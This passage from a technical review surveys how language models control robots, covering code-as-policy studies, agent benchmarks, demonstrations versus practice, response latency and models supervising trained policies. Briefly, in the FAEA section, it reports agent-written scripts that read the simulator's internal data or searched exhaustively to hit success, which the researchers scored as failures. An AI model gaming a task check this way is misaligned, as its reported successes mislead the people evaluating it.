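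The gap is too wide to be chance, but the comparison has weak points. Jia and colleagues adapted both rival systems to their own robot, and specialists in those systems might have got better results. Fixed programs are also meant for repetition. ASPIRE's program for two pairs ran in 2.9 minutes with no model costs, against 9.2 minutes and $4.47 for Agent as Policy. Preparing the program took about an hour and cost $18.90. If it had worked reliably, its total cost would have been lower from the fifth run and its total time from the tenth. For a job that repeats thousands of times with parts held in fixtures, a fixed program is probably still the right choice.

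The choice of model matters as much here as it did on RoboDojo. On the two-pair assembly, Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in all five attempts, Claude Fable 5.1 in three, GPT-5.6 Terra in one and GPT-5.6 Luna in none.

Checking everything with the model is also slow. In one four-pair attempt that lasted 49 minutes, planning and reasoning took 68% of the time and the robot's movements 24%. Jia and colleagues therefore built a second version, in which the model submits a short sequence of measurements and motions. Software runs the sequence and checks each step against the result of the one before. If a depth reading is missing or the arm lands off target, the software stops and returns fresh observations to the model. It also cancels any stored measurement that contact with an object may have made wrong.

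With routine checks left to software, the average time on the five task setups tested this way fell by more than half, and the time for the four-pair assembly fell from 37 to 7.6 minutes. Astra succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, compared with 47 of 50 before on the same setups, so the change doesn't seem to have reduced reliability.

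## Letting the model write the control program

In code as policy, the model writes a program that reads the sensors, does the calculations and sends the commands. The robot's computer runs this program without waiting for the model, whereas in Jia and colleagues' second version, software ran only a few steps between the model's replies. A simple program can react within milliseconds, while a language model usually needs seconds to reply.

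The approach takes its name from Code as Policies, a 2022 system by Jacky Liang and colleagues. It gave a language model a set of functions for finding objects and moving an arm, and the model combined them into a program for each instruction. Programs can include loops, conditions and arithmetic, so "move every block that is left of the bowl" takes a few lines of code. SayCan, which picked one skill at a time from a list, could not express that directly.

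### Two small programs

Suppose a 50 cm pole has a 1 kg weight at the top and a motor at its hinge. If the pole leans by 1° and the motor does nothing, it will lean by 30° less than a second later. The models that Berman and colleagues tested needed at least two and a half seconds per command, so a model driving this motor directly would see the pole fall before it could correct anything. It could instead write this program:

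```
Kp = 15      # newton-metres per radian of lean
Kd = 3       # newton-metres per radian per second

every 0.01 seconds:
    lean, speed = read_sensors()        # lean is 0 when upright
    torque = -Kp * lean - Kd * speed
    set_motor(torque)
```

This is the same spring-and-damper rule that joint targets use, with "upright" as the target. At a lean of 1°, it pushes back about three times as hard as gravity pulls. With these constants, the pole stays up only if the delay between measuring and pushing is less than about a tenth of a second. The program is easily fast enough, but every language model in these tests is far too slow.

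However, the model has to choose both constants before it sees the pole move. If Kp is below 4.9, the pole falls, because gravity's turning force grows faster with the lean than the motor's does. Adding 2.5 kg to the top raises the minimum to about 17. A program that worked with a Kp of 15 then fails, and keeps using that value until the model revises it.

A grasp routine looks quite different:

```
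repeat up to 3 times:
    picture, depth = read_camera()
    outline = find_object(picture, "red block")
    if there is no outline: stop, "block not found"
    target = grasp_point(outline, depth)     # robot's coordinates
    open_gripper()
    move_to(10 cm above target)
    move_to(target)
    close_gripper()
    move_to(10 cm above target)
    if finger_gap() > 3 cm: stop, "holding block"
stop, "three misses"
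```

The block stays still, so speed matters less here. One reply replaces most of the ten model calls in the previous section's invented episode, and the program can pick up the next block without another call. But like ASPIRE's frozen programs, this one can only retry in the way its author planned. If the camera's calibration is off by 4 cm, the program takes three new pictures, makes the same error with each and misses three times. The model in the invented episode corrected an error of that size because it could see the block in the wrist camera's picture. If the fingers close on a cup instead of the block, the program still reports success because the gap between them is wider than 3 cm.

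Writing a program makes balancing possible for a language model, which could not do it otherwise. For grasping, a program saves time and money, but the model can't use its judgement at the moment of contact. Most recent systems try to keep some of the savings and some of the judgement by letting the model read what happened and write another program.

### What ready-made functions hide

In the grasp routine, `find_object` and `grasp_point` handle most of the difficult steps, and somebody has to write them. Fu (2026), in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning*, makes this criticism of code as policy generally. Earlier systems often came with functions such as `pick_and_place()`, so their success might have been due more to the engineers than to the model. In one of the dissertation's examples, Gemini 3 Pro lifts a red cube with a short program that gets its grasp pose from a single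 function call. Without that function, the model needs over 30 lines to outline the cube in the picture, plan possible grasps from the depth readings, choose one and convert it to the robot's coordinates.

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) measured how much these functions matter by testing 12 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on seven simulated tasks, from lifting a cube to passing an object between two arms. Each model ran every task 100 times at each of several levels of help. At the easiest level, the program could call ready-made functions and got exact object positions from the simulator. At the next, it had the same functions but had to work from camera and depth images. A harder level provided only the basic functions that engineers use, such as inverse kinematics, with examples of how to call them. The hardest level removed the examples.

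Average success fell at every step down. Crashes account for only part of the fall, and the rest came from programs that ran properly but failed at the task. At the hardest level, no model matched programs that seven members of the team had written with the same functions, which succeeded 88.5% of the time. That comparison is harsh on the models, because the human programmers tested and debugged their code, for a few hours on the simple tasks and for two to three weeks each on inserting a peg and handing over an object. The models had one attempt, without seeing the result.

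### What repeated attempts recover

Fu and colleagues then let the models run a program, read its printed output and error messages, and write another one, without resetting the scene. This helped most models. Some added print statements to check the software's estimate of an object's position. Adding camera pictures to the text feedback made the results worse. Results were best when a separate model described in words what had changed since the last picture. With these descriptions, Gemini 3 Pro did better using basic functions than it had using ready-made ones in a single attempt.

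The models' difficulty with pictures may have been temporary. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer Claude models that Berman and colleagues tested no longer did better with written descriptions.

CaP-Agent0, the team's own system, combines the written descriptions with two other aids. The model can call nine helper functions, which Gemini 3 Pro selected from programs that had already worked, so it doesn't have to rewrite the same coordinate conversions. The system also requests nine candidate programs at each turn and has a model merge them into one. Using only basic functions, CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. However, the human programs were fixed in advance, while CaP-Agent0 could look at the scene after a failure and write a new program, so the result is better evidence for the value of checking and retrying than for which side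 writes better code.

A test on a simulated wheeled humanoid makes the same point. The robot had to find a radio or a soda can and pick it up, with 25 attempts per object:

| Controller | Radio | Soda can |
|---|---|---|
| One program written by the model | 24% | 32% |
| CaP-Agent0 | 56% | 72% |
| Human program | 36% | 72% |

With the single programs, the robot often drove too close to the radio and lost sight of it, or failed when it knocked the can over. CaP-Agent0 could back off for a better view or plan a new grasp. On the radio, it succeeded 14 times and the human program nine, a difference that could easily be chance.

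Fu and colleagues also compared CaP-Agent0 with π0.5, the VLA from the first section, on 30 LIBERO-PRO tasks. When the objects had swapped places, CaP-Agent0 succeeded in about 20% of attempts and π0.5 in 25%. When the instruction named a different object, CaP-Agent0 succeeded in 16% and π0.5 in under 1%. The second result fits the earlier evidence that trained policies often ignore the wording of an instruction, but both systems failed most of the time. CaP-Agent0's image software often outlined the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup can. Many of CaP-Agent0's grasps came in at an angle and knocked over neighbouring objects, because it had no collision-avoiding motion planner. Robo-Harness K1 later did far better on the same two kinds of change, though with a newer model and more help from the simulator.

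Fine-tuning the model can also help, although it is then no longer an off-the-shelf LLM. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, by rewarding programs that worked in simulation. Before training, its programs often skipped picking up the cube they were supposed to stack. Training raised its stacking success rate from 4% to 44% in simulation and from 3 of 25 attempts to 19 of 25 on a real arm. The skill probably carried over to the real arm because the programs call the same functions in both settings and never handle camera images directly.

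### FAEA and the value of exact positions

Much higher figures came from Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*. Their system, FAEA, is Claude Opus 4.5 running in the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's general software for building agents, which they left unmodified. The agent reads the simulator's documentation, writes a script for the robot, runs it and revises it until the simulator reports success or the agent gives up. These are the January 2026 results:

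| Benchmark | Tests | Success | Average runs per task, by category |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 120 tasks | 84.9% | 2.2 to 9.7 |
| ManiSkill3 | 14 tasks, five layouts each | 85.7% | 1.1 to 25.6 |
| MetaWorld | 50 tasks | 96% | 1.0 to 1.4 |

In one LIBERO task, the robot had to put a black bowl on a cabinet, and the first script failed to lift the bowl. The agent compared coordinates and found that the bowl had moved almost 5 cm by the time the gripper arrived, so the gripper must have been pushing it. The agent then wrote another script to compare the positions of the fingertips and the rim, worked out that the gripper had to come straight down, and succeeded on the fifth attempt.

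This reasoning depended on privileged state, whereas the trained policies that Tsui and colleagues list for comparison mostly worked from camera images. A robot that relies on cameras has to estimate the bowl's position, and an error of a centimetre or two could have hidden the cause of the failure or suggested a false one.

The ManiSkill3 figures give an idea of how much exact positions are worth. Diffusion Policy, a method for training robot policies from recordings, learned each task from 100 demonstrations, once with exact state and once with pictures:

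| Task | FAEA, exact state | Diffusion Policy, exact state | Diffusion Policy, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Push a cube | 100% | 95% | 41% |
| Stack cubes | 100% | 90% | 61% |
| Insert a peg | 0% | 38% | 0% |

FAEA has almost no lead on the cube tasks over the policy that had the same kind of information, and it does much worse on the peg task, though it has the advantage of needing no demonstrations. Comparing it with the last column would inflate its lead on the cube tasks by the 24 to 54 points that Diffusion Policy lost when it had to work from images.

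The two kinds of figure also count different things. A trained policy's success rate is the share of attempts that work, while FAEA's is the share of tests for which the agent eventually found a working script, with the simulator resetting the scene between runs. When Tsui and colleagues capped the agent at ten runs per LIBERO task, it solved 70.6% instead of 84.9%, and neither figure is a first-attempt rate.

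An agent that may try anything can also find solutions that nobody intended. On MetaWorld, one script read the simulator's internal data and another searched exhaustively through final poses. Tsui and colleagues counted both as failures; otherwise the score would have been 100%. They also warn that repeated debugging could go wrong on a real robot, because if the estimated position is always off in the same direction, each new script may repeat the same wrong correction. They see the system as more useful for generating training examples in simulation, or for planning above an ordinary controller, than for controlling a robot in real time.

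### A robot dog, a beach ball and a drone

On real hardware, a large part of the work is getting the robot's sensors and controls to respond to a program at all. In August 2025 Anthropic asked two teams of employees, none of them robotics experts, to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude Opus 4.1 and the other could not. When Opus 4.1 worked on its own, it got stuck connecting to the robot.

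Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated most of the tasks in June 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, approved commands and allowed the model to start each new task. The model's figures are averages over three trials where they are times:

| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
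| Time for the four tasks that both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Time for all five tasks | Not finished | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

The tasks included connecting to the camera and the laser scanner and detecting the ball. Opus 4.7 quickly found a working way to connect, while the human teams had lost time trying several. It also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude, and about as much as the team without Claude, which completed fewer tasks. With only one team in each condition, the exact ratios mean little, but a gap this large is hard to explain by one team's bad luck.

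These times measure how fast the model can write software for a robot that already walks. Ilie and colleagues point out that none of the tasks involved developing low-level control. Opus 4.7 failed when the ball had to move precisely. Its program got the robot behind the ball, ready to push it back, but controlled the pushes poorly. The people who tried to program this in 2025 also failed. After some practice, people could push the ball back using a hand-held controller, because they could see it drift and adjust the next push. A program can do the same only if its author works out beforehand how the ball responds to a push. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was capable of the task.

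Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* ran a similar test with a small drone that had to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs split the job into five programming tasks and set a baseline for each, using algorithms that its staff had developed with coding agents. Claude Fable 5 did best of the 15 models. Its best runs passed the baseline on every task except building a map of the office from video, and its average run passed it on three tasks. On the real drone, Fable 5's programs followed a person better than the baseline did, but errors in the map led to navigation errors, and the drone flew into a wall that the model had misidentified as a doorway.

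### Two hands at a piano

The piano test by Zhang and colleagues required much faster and more detailed control. GPT-6 Astra had to write a program that played an 88-key piano with two simulated hands, sending 45 joint commands every 0.05 seconds, or 900 a second. It received the notes, the position of every key, the hands' joint angles and, after each practice run, a record of which keys had sounded when. The researchers did not give it human fingerings or the solution of a policy trained by trial and error, and did not let it train a neural network. Astra could revise its code and practise in the simulator any number of times.

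They scored the playing with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the hands play wrong notes or miss right ones:

| Piece | Notes | F1 | Runs, including the final one | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Twinkle", one hand | 14 | 0.907 | 22 | 31 minutes |
| "Twinkle", two hands | 34 | 0.902 | 33 | 34 minutes |
| Excerpt from a Chopin nocturne | 117 | 0.599 | 150 | 40 minutes |

On the two-handed "Twinkle", an easy piece, Astra's program was about as good as the trained policy, whose recorded movements scored 0.886 in the same set-up. In the nocturne, the program missed many notes or let go of them too soon, and it stopped after 150 runs without reaching its own target of 0.9.

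Zhang and colleagues tested whether the finished two-handed program could play new music without letting Astra revise it. The program played a C major scale as well as the piece it had practised (0.903), and it also played "Twinkle" well at a faster tempo (0.883). But it scored 0.556 on a D major scale and 0.683 on "Twinkle" two semitones higher. C major uses only white keys and D major needs two black ones, so the finger positions may have suited only the white keys, although this test isn't enough to confirm that.

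Astra also tried the piece without a controller, using a fixed list of 161 sets of joint targets that it had refined through practice. Played back blindly, the list scored 0.920 on the two-handed "Twinkle", slightly more than the program. A memorised movement was enough for a performance that never changes, but the program could also take a different musical score as input.

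## Giving the model one demonstration or some practice

GPT-6 Astra had plenty of practice while it wrote its piano programs, but no example of how to finger the pieces. Other tests give the model an example but not much practice, and the two kinds of help have different effects.

Suppose a robot has to hang a mug on a hook. A demonstration, such as pictures of another robot doing it, can show that the handle must face the hook. Practice means complete attempts that don't count towards the score, and the model keeps its notes or code from them. It might learn that this gripper always lands a centimetre low. A retry, such as grasping the mug again after it slips, happens within the attempt that counts. The model's weights stay the same, so anything it learns has to fit in the text and pictures it receives.

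### How an example reaches the model

In 2024 RoboPrompt, a system by Yida Yin and colleagues, gave language models examples of robot actions written as text and had them predict new actions. Recent models can also take pictures as input. Zhang and colleagues tried two forms of demonstration on the simulated RoboDojo tasks. One was a series of camera pictures, each with the gripper pose in the same numerical form as Astra's own commands, and the other described the same movement in prose, without pictures. *JustRUA* (2026), a controlled study of robot agents built on GPT-6, used 16 still pictures from a successful attempt, without the poses.

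Pictures of a demonstration show which part of the mug the fingers hold, but the model has to estimate the distances. Recorded poses give exact distances, but only for the arrangement of objects in the recording. If a 5 cm block stood 8 cm further left in the example, a model that shifts its target a quarter of the way towards the old position will miss by 2 cm, which is more than the gripper's clearance on each side.

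### The RoboDojo experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested Astra on ten layouts of each of 34 tasks after giving it one example of the task, always from a different layout than the one being tested. They compared the results with Astra's earlier results without an example on the same 340 pairs of task and layout. Astra made one attempt at each pair in each condition.

| Example given | Successes in all 340 attempts | On the 15 tasks Astra never solved without an example | On the 19 tasks it solved at least once |
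|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 (22.9%) | 0 of 150 | 78 of 190 |
| Pictures and gripper poses | 61 (17.9%) | 2 of 150 | 59 of 190 |
| Text | 44 (12.9%) | 0 of 150 | 44 of 190 |

The pictures turned 31 failures into successes and 48 successes into failures. With the text, 18 attempts improved and 52 got worse. If an example made no difference, changes in each direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 48 to 31 would occur about 7% of the time, so the loss with pictures could be due to chance. The loss with text almost certainly isn't, since a split at least as uneven as 52 to 18 would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. Text helped on only one of the 34 tasks, press_by_number, which the first section describes.

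The last two columns need careful reading because the tasks were grouped by their results without an example. A task that Astra once solved by luck is in the last column, and Astra will probably do worse on it next time, whatever the prompt contains. Scores in the middle column could only rise, and they rose very little.

Zhang and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Astra may already have the right plan but lack the precision to carry it out, in which case an example adds little. Or it may copy positions from the example's layout into a scene where they are wrong. The first would explain why examples didn't help, but not why they hurt. Copying could plausibly explain the losses, although a longer prompt might also have distracted the model.

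Giving Astra an example from the same layout it faces wouldn't show whether it fails because it copies positions or because it lacks precision. Success would rise in either case. If Astra copies positions, they would now be right, and if it lacks precision, the example would contain the exact poses that it can't work out for itself.

A better test of copying would keep the scene fixed and use two examples in which the object's position differs by 10 cm. If Astra's first grasp target moves when the example changes, Astra is copying. To test the other explanation, that the need for precision hid the benefit of examples, the researchers could make the task physically easier, for instance by widening the slots or letting software finish the last few centimetres of each grasp. If that explanation is right, examples should then start to help. A third run with an equally long example of an unrelated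 task would measure the effect of prompt length.

### When examples changed the plan

The mahjong task make_kong, which Astra never completed in the RoboDojo ranking, supports the idea that execution was the limit. In *JustRUA*, the model never passed the tile from one arm to the other without an example. With one, it copied the handover. One arm flipped the tile and set it down in the middle of the table, and the other carried it to the end of the row, but the attempt failed later. Across the study's tasks, the model dropped objects 26 times without an example, 20 times with a picture example and 17 times with a text example. The prompt included a sensible one-sentence instruction to follow the example's order and geometry without copying its coordinates.

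Giving more examples doesn't necessarily help either. *VICTR* (2026), a paper on supplying examples to trained robot policies, includes a small pilot in which Astra received ten demonstrations of each task and had to cite the parts it used. On fitting a square onto a peg, Astra succeeded 20% of the time with or without the demonstrations, although its partial progress rose from 40% to 50% with them. On a sorting task it never succeeded, and its progress was 4.4% in both cases. Demonstrations helped π0.5, a trained policy, more. The paper attributes this difference to Astra's ability to plan an unfamiliar task from the instruction and the current pictures, and suggests that Astra would benefit more from its own earlier attempts, marked as successes or failures.

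The strongest evidence that demonstrations help comes from Zhou and colleagues, who tested Astra on nine kinds of task that need careful positioning, with four scene variants each. Astra succeeded in 4 of 36 cases without demonstrations and in 18 with them. With demonstrations, it improved from zero to three successes in four attempts at handling one mug, and from zero to four at handling two mugs. It still failed every time at storing a package.

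A rise from 4 to 18 is too large to be luck. Zhou and colleagues think the demonstrations helped Astra choose how to turn the gripper, adjust the object and order the steps. That may be why performance on mugs improved so much, since it is easy to pick up a mug in a way that makes the next step impossible. Many of the RoboDojo tasks that Astra never solved, such as inserting tubes, need precision that pictures can't provide. This would explain why the two studies got different results, but their demonstrations and tasks differed in other ways too, so it remains a guess.

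### What practice improves

When Berman and colleagues gave Claude models simple control problems such as balancing a pendulum, newer models did better than older ones mostly on later attempts. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 improved far more from one attempt to the next than Opus 4 and 4.1, whose first attempts were very slightly better. Claude Mythos Preview was an exception because many of its first attempts at the pendulum were sound.

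In one of their navigation tests, the model received an overhead map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write all the walking commands for a four-legged robot in advance. It had no camera and could not make corrections along the way. Models generally struggled at first, but all of them did better after practising on the same course. Mythos Preview needed only one practice run to succeed, the Opus models needed several, and even smaller models succeeded with enough runs.

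On a longer and harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 finished once, even after twenty practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models were learning one particular sequence of commands rather than how to plan in general. Uncorrected errors also add up. A robot that leaves a corner 5° off course will be almost 90 cm out of line after ten metres, so a blind plan with many corners works only if nearly all of them are right in the same run.

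The models Berman and colleagues tested also relied mainly on recent experience. When the researchers cut most of the earlier conversation from attempts at the kitchen chores, keeping the first ten turns and the latest six or twelve, only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse, and some weaker models did better. In the October test of Astra described earlier, removing the record of earlier decisions halved success, but that removed even what the model had just tried. For retries within an attempt, the last few failures seem to be the part of the record worth keeping.

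Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test that, unlike repeating the same course, doesn't reward memorisation. In AA-Robotics-Sim, which the independent testing firm released on 25 November, each model controls a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid and gets five practice episodes per task, each in a new scene. The firm then deletes everything except the files the model wrote, such as notes, code and reusable skills. The model starts each of ten scored episodes with a copy of those files, in a room with different lighting, layout and task details. A saved list of joint angles would be of little use, but a note on how far the fingers must close might help.

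All the scores, including the top score of 71 out of 100 for GPT-6.2 Astra, were measured after practice, so they don't show on their own how much the practice helped. Five episodes of practice were not enough for some skills. No model got any laundry to stay in the washing machine, and only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes. Most models did play the whole melody on a toy piano in most episodes.

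### Robot models that learn from one example

In August 2026, two companies reported that, in their own tests, models trained on robot data could learn a task from a single demonstration.

Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a network that takes in up to 30 seconds of video and other sensor data and outputs motions 100 times a second. A person using a pair of handheld grippers, or a robot, demonstrates a task, and the recording, which lasts 3 to 12 seconds, goes into the network's input. The robot then performs the task without any change to the network's weights. It succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet.

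After ten small updates to the model's weights, using about 50 demonstrations per task, the average rose to 83%, but this is fast training and no longer one-shot in the sense used here. Generalist AI doesn't report how often the model succeeded at the ten tasks without a demonstration, so it is hard to tell how much the demonstration contributed to the 59%.

The model could also combine two demonstrations. When the prompt contained a recording of someone unzipping a pouch and another of someone taking money out of it, the robot did both in a row and added the movements in between. Generalist AI did not train the model specifically to use examples, and says the ability came from eight months of training on recordings of physical work.

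Skild AI trained its model S1 on data in which only a demonstration specifies the task, and that demonstration may come from a different scene, camera angle or body. A model that only copied positions would do badly in such training. *Introducing S1* compares two versions trained on the same 100,000 hours of data, one given its task as a single video and the other as written instructions. On tasks that neither had seen in training, the version with the video succeeded at 66% of steps and the one with written instructions at 9%.

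These figures are success rates for individual steps, and a person intervened after each failure so that the robot could attempt the rest. If a task had ten steps and each succeeded independently 66% of the time, the robot would finish unaided in under 2% of attempts. The comparison between the two versions is more informative than either figure, and it favours Chris Paxton's argument that a demonstration specifies a task better than language, at least for models of this type. The language version needed about 380 training demonstrations per task to match the video version. With 2,000, it reached 86% and surpassed the video version.

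Skild AI also varied how far the scene differed from the video. S1 handled objects that had been moved by 30 cm and turned by 45°, as well as different objects of the same kind. Success fell sharply only when half the movements had to switch to the other arm. Nobody has published the same test for Astra, though it would show directly whether Astra copies positions.

A likely reason for the difference is that these networks can use an example directly. They output continuous motion, so a recording of a wrist turning a lid helps them turn one. Astra instead sends a gripper pose every few seconds, and it often already has the right plan.

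### When an example is worth giving

It makes sense to start without a demonstration and see how the first attempts fail. If the model leaves out a step, such as passing the tile to the other arm, or holds the object in a way that blocks the next step, a demonstration may well fix it. If the plan is right but the gripper misses by a few millimetres, better cameras or a fixture will help more.

For a general-purpose model, pictures of the important moments are the safer choice, since the text-only example did worst on RoboDojo. The prompt should say that the example comes from another layout. Its positions are better given relative to the object, such as "fingers 3 cm below the rim", than as coordinates on the table. If a fixture always holds the part in the same place, however, exact poses are useful because copying them is correct. For a model like S1, the natural form is a short video,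 which a person can record in minutes.

Practice suits jobs that the robot will repeat. The model should save what it learns as a program or as notes about the robot, and someone should then test the result on layouts that weren't used for practice. Practising on a real robot requires a person to reset the table between runs, and paying that person can easily cost more than running the model.

It is easy to misjudge from a few runs whether a demonstration or practice helped. Detecting a drop from 23% to 18%, the size of the RoboDojo loss with pictures, would take roughly 1,000 separate attempts with the example and 1,000 without. Detecting a jump from 11% to 50%, like the one Zhou and colleagues measured, takes about 20 of each. For a single robot, an example that makes no visible difference after 20 attempts is usually not worth keeping in the prompt.

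## Coping with slow responses and using trained robot policies

Demonstrations and practice runs do not make a language model answer faster. A legged robot's joints need 83 commands a second, and the models that Berman and colleagues tested in July 2026 were roughly 200 to 400 times too slow for this, even without the extended reasoning that recent models can do before they answer.

Packing more commands into each reply doesn't close this gap. One reply can hold joint targets for the next half second, but if the robot stumbles after a tenth of a second, the remaining targets are wrong and can't be corrected until the next reply. For anything that can fall or roll away, the delay between a picture and the motion based on it matters most.

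### What a delay costs

If a 5 cm block moves along a conveyor belt at 10 cm a second and the model takes five seconds to respond, the block travels 50 cm, and a gripper sent to its old position misses it. A gripper that opens to 8 cm has 1.5 cm to spare on each side of the block, so the system would have to locate the block, choose an action and move the gripper into place within 0.15 seconds.

The model can instead aim ahead of the block, but then it has to predict the block's position. A 5% error in the estimated belt speed puts the block 2.5 cm from the predicted spot after five seconds. The model's reply time is also uncertain, and each extra second moves the block another 10 cm. Software can remove the timing error by holding the open gripper further down the belt and closing it when a sensor detects the block.

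Response times measured since July are no better. *AgentRoboCritic* reports a median of 31.9 seconds between GPT-6 Astra's latest observation and its next motion, including any calculations in between. The median for the trained policy π0.5 on the same 74 tasks was 0.11 seconds. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports a median of 24.84 seconds per request on a real robot. In that study, waiting for the model took about 90% of the running time, and both successful manipulation runs lasted over an hour.

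| Controller | Typical time per decision | Distance the block moves |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.11 s | 1 cm |
| Models of July 2026, no extended reasoning | 2.5 to 5 s | 25 to 50 cm |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, high reasoning | 15 to 60 s | 1.5 to 6 m |
| GPT-6 Astra, real robot | 25 s | 2.5 m |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated tasks | 32 s | 3.2 m |

The figures for Opus are rough because Berman and colleagues took them from their logs rather than from a formal timing study. Astra's delay also varies a lot, from 5 to 47 seconds for the middle half of the 74 tasks.

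### Ways to buy time

Asking the model to reason less can save time, but it can also make the model locate objects less accurately. In *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026), Astra estimated the positions of objects from camera images with a median error of 7.0 cm at the highest reasoning setting tested and 11.2 cm at the medium one. On 20 simulated RoboLab tasks with three attempts each, Astra succeeded in 39 of 60 attempts at the highest setting, taking 13.9 minutes per attempt, and in 35 at medium, taking 10.5 minutes. The difference of four successes could be due to chance. The weaker models GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra succeeded in about 40% of attempts and took over 12 minutes per attempt, longer than Astra at medium.

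A simulator can be paused while the model works out its next command. In one test by the Galbot Team, 30 seconds of simulated walking took 250 calls to Astra at an average of 39.86 seconds each, so the physics was frozen for almost three hours. *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026), a study of the computing needs of VLAs, notes that the real world cannot be paused, and that a robot sending 30 commands a second during delicate contact must get each answer within 33 milliseconds. The nearest real equivalent is to stop a conveyor belt, or to give the model only jobs in which everything lies still until the arm touches it. That works for much tabletop work, and the only drawback is lower throughput. A score from a paused simulator is therefore a fair guide to how well a model can stack blocks, but not to whether it can catch a moving one.

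Sending several motions in one reply saves waiting time. When Wu and colleagues allowed this, the average attempt fell from 14.6 to 10.5 minutes and successes rose from 50 to 54 out of 60. Astra used the option in about 30% of cases, sending three motions on average, typically to approach, grasp and lift an object, or to lower it, release it and withdraw. However, the model gets no picture between the motions, so the option suits sequences in which little can go wrong midway.

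Models are also poor at judging how long a motion should take. Wu and colleagues varied how many time steps each command lasted, but Astra chose similar targets regardless. With 30 steps per command, the arm moved slowly and often ran out of time, and the success rate was 21.7%. With four steps, it often stopped short of the target, and the rate was 40.0%. Eight steps worked best, at 58.3%.

A robot could also keep moving while the model works on its next answer. Trained policies often run this way, but it makes their information older, as *VLALagBench* (2026) sets out. If a reply takes as long as *L* motion steps, the first *L* steps of the new plan are already useless when it arrives. The robot skips them and follows the next *L* while it waits for another reply. The picture behind the plan is *L* steps old at the start of that stretch and 2*L* − 1 steps old at the end, so its average age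 is

$$\frac{L + (2L-1)}{2} = \frac{3L-1}{2}$$

For a policy that replies in 0.1 seconds and moves in steps of 0.05 seconds, *L* is 2 and the average age of the picture it acts on is 0.125 seconds. The block on the belt moves about 1 cm in that time. With a five-second reply, *L* is 100, the average age is about 7.5 seconds, and the block moves 75 cm. The arm never stops, but it acts on older pictures than it would if it waited for each reply and then made one short motion.

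Language models also have to guess where the arm will be when the reply arrives, and Astra did this badly. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the average share of subtasks completed fell from 68% to 54% when Astra moved the arm while thinking, and attempts took two minutes longer.

A program written by the language model reacts in milliseconds, but only in ways programmed in advance. Ordinary tracking software can also handle some of the fast reactions, as it did with moving objects in the tests by Dai and colleagues. The remaining option is for a trained policy to control the fast motion while the language model supervises it.

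### Supervising a trained policy

Berman and colleagues let language models overrule the motions proposed by MolmoAct, a VLA, on the LIBERO kitchen chores. This worked much better than direct control, but every language model did substantially worse than MolmoAct on its own.

Most of the harm to performance came from models changing proposed motions unnecessarily. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 left the most proposals unchanged. Claude Mythos Preview was the best of the group at controlling the arm directly, but it scored below both of them because it replaced motions that would have worked.

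Berman and colleagues then built three new tasks in the same scenes. MolmoAct alone failed every attempt at these, so a supervisor couldn't make the results worse. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 completed some attempts, and Mythos Preview completed a significant share. The newer Opus models accepted far fewer proposals than on the familiar tasks, so they had detected that the policy was failing even when they couldn't fix the problem. Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted proposals about as often on the new tasks as on the familiar ones, which suggests that they weren't judging them at all. Each model had only 36 attempts on the new tasks, so small differences between models mean little.

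Astra was a more useful supervisor in the Galbot Team's September tests. It reviewed each motion π0.5 proposed, then either kept up to the first 15 steps or substituted a short correction of its own.

| Test (ten tasks, 50 attempts each) | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Astra reviewing π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, success | 16% | 26% | 48% |
| RoboLab, success | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| Many-fingered hands, score out of 100 | 44.2 | 16.6 | 61.6 |

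In the first and third tests, π0.5 had trained on the benchmark's own tasks. It knew the movements, and Astra corrected it when a grasp missed or an object ended up in the wrong place. Astra supplied only 14% of the motion steps on RoboDojo and 12% with the hands. On RoboLab, π0.5 had never trained on the tasks, and its proposals gave Astra little to work with. (The 16% comes from published results, not from the same layouts, and is low partly because of how the Galbot Team chose the tasks.)

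Reviewing every proposal improves the motions but doesn't solve the problem of delay, because the robot still waits for each review. Wu and colleagues measured this by adding a VLA to their best setup in two ways:

| Setup | Success, 60 attempts | Time per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Astra alone | 90.0% | 10.5 minutes |
| Astra refines every VLA proposal | 96.7% | 14.8 minutes |
| Astra decides when to let the VLA act | 58.3% | 4.4 minutes |

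Astra was more than twice as fast when it could delegate motions to the VLA as when it worked alone, but far less reliable. It delegated most of the motions, including many that the VLA was bad at. Wu and colleagues suggest that a record of the VLA's past successes and failures might help Astra choose which motions to delegate, but they haven't tested this.

### EBench

In October, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at delegation in *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*. EBench has 510 test episodes covering 26 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot on wheels, from putting a remote control in its holder to tightening a nut. Astra received the same three camera views and robot readings as the trained policies, without depth or calibration data, plus an annotated example of each task.

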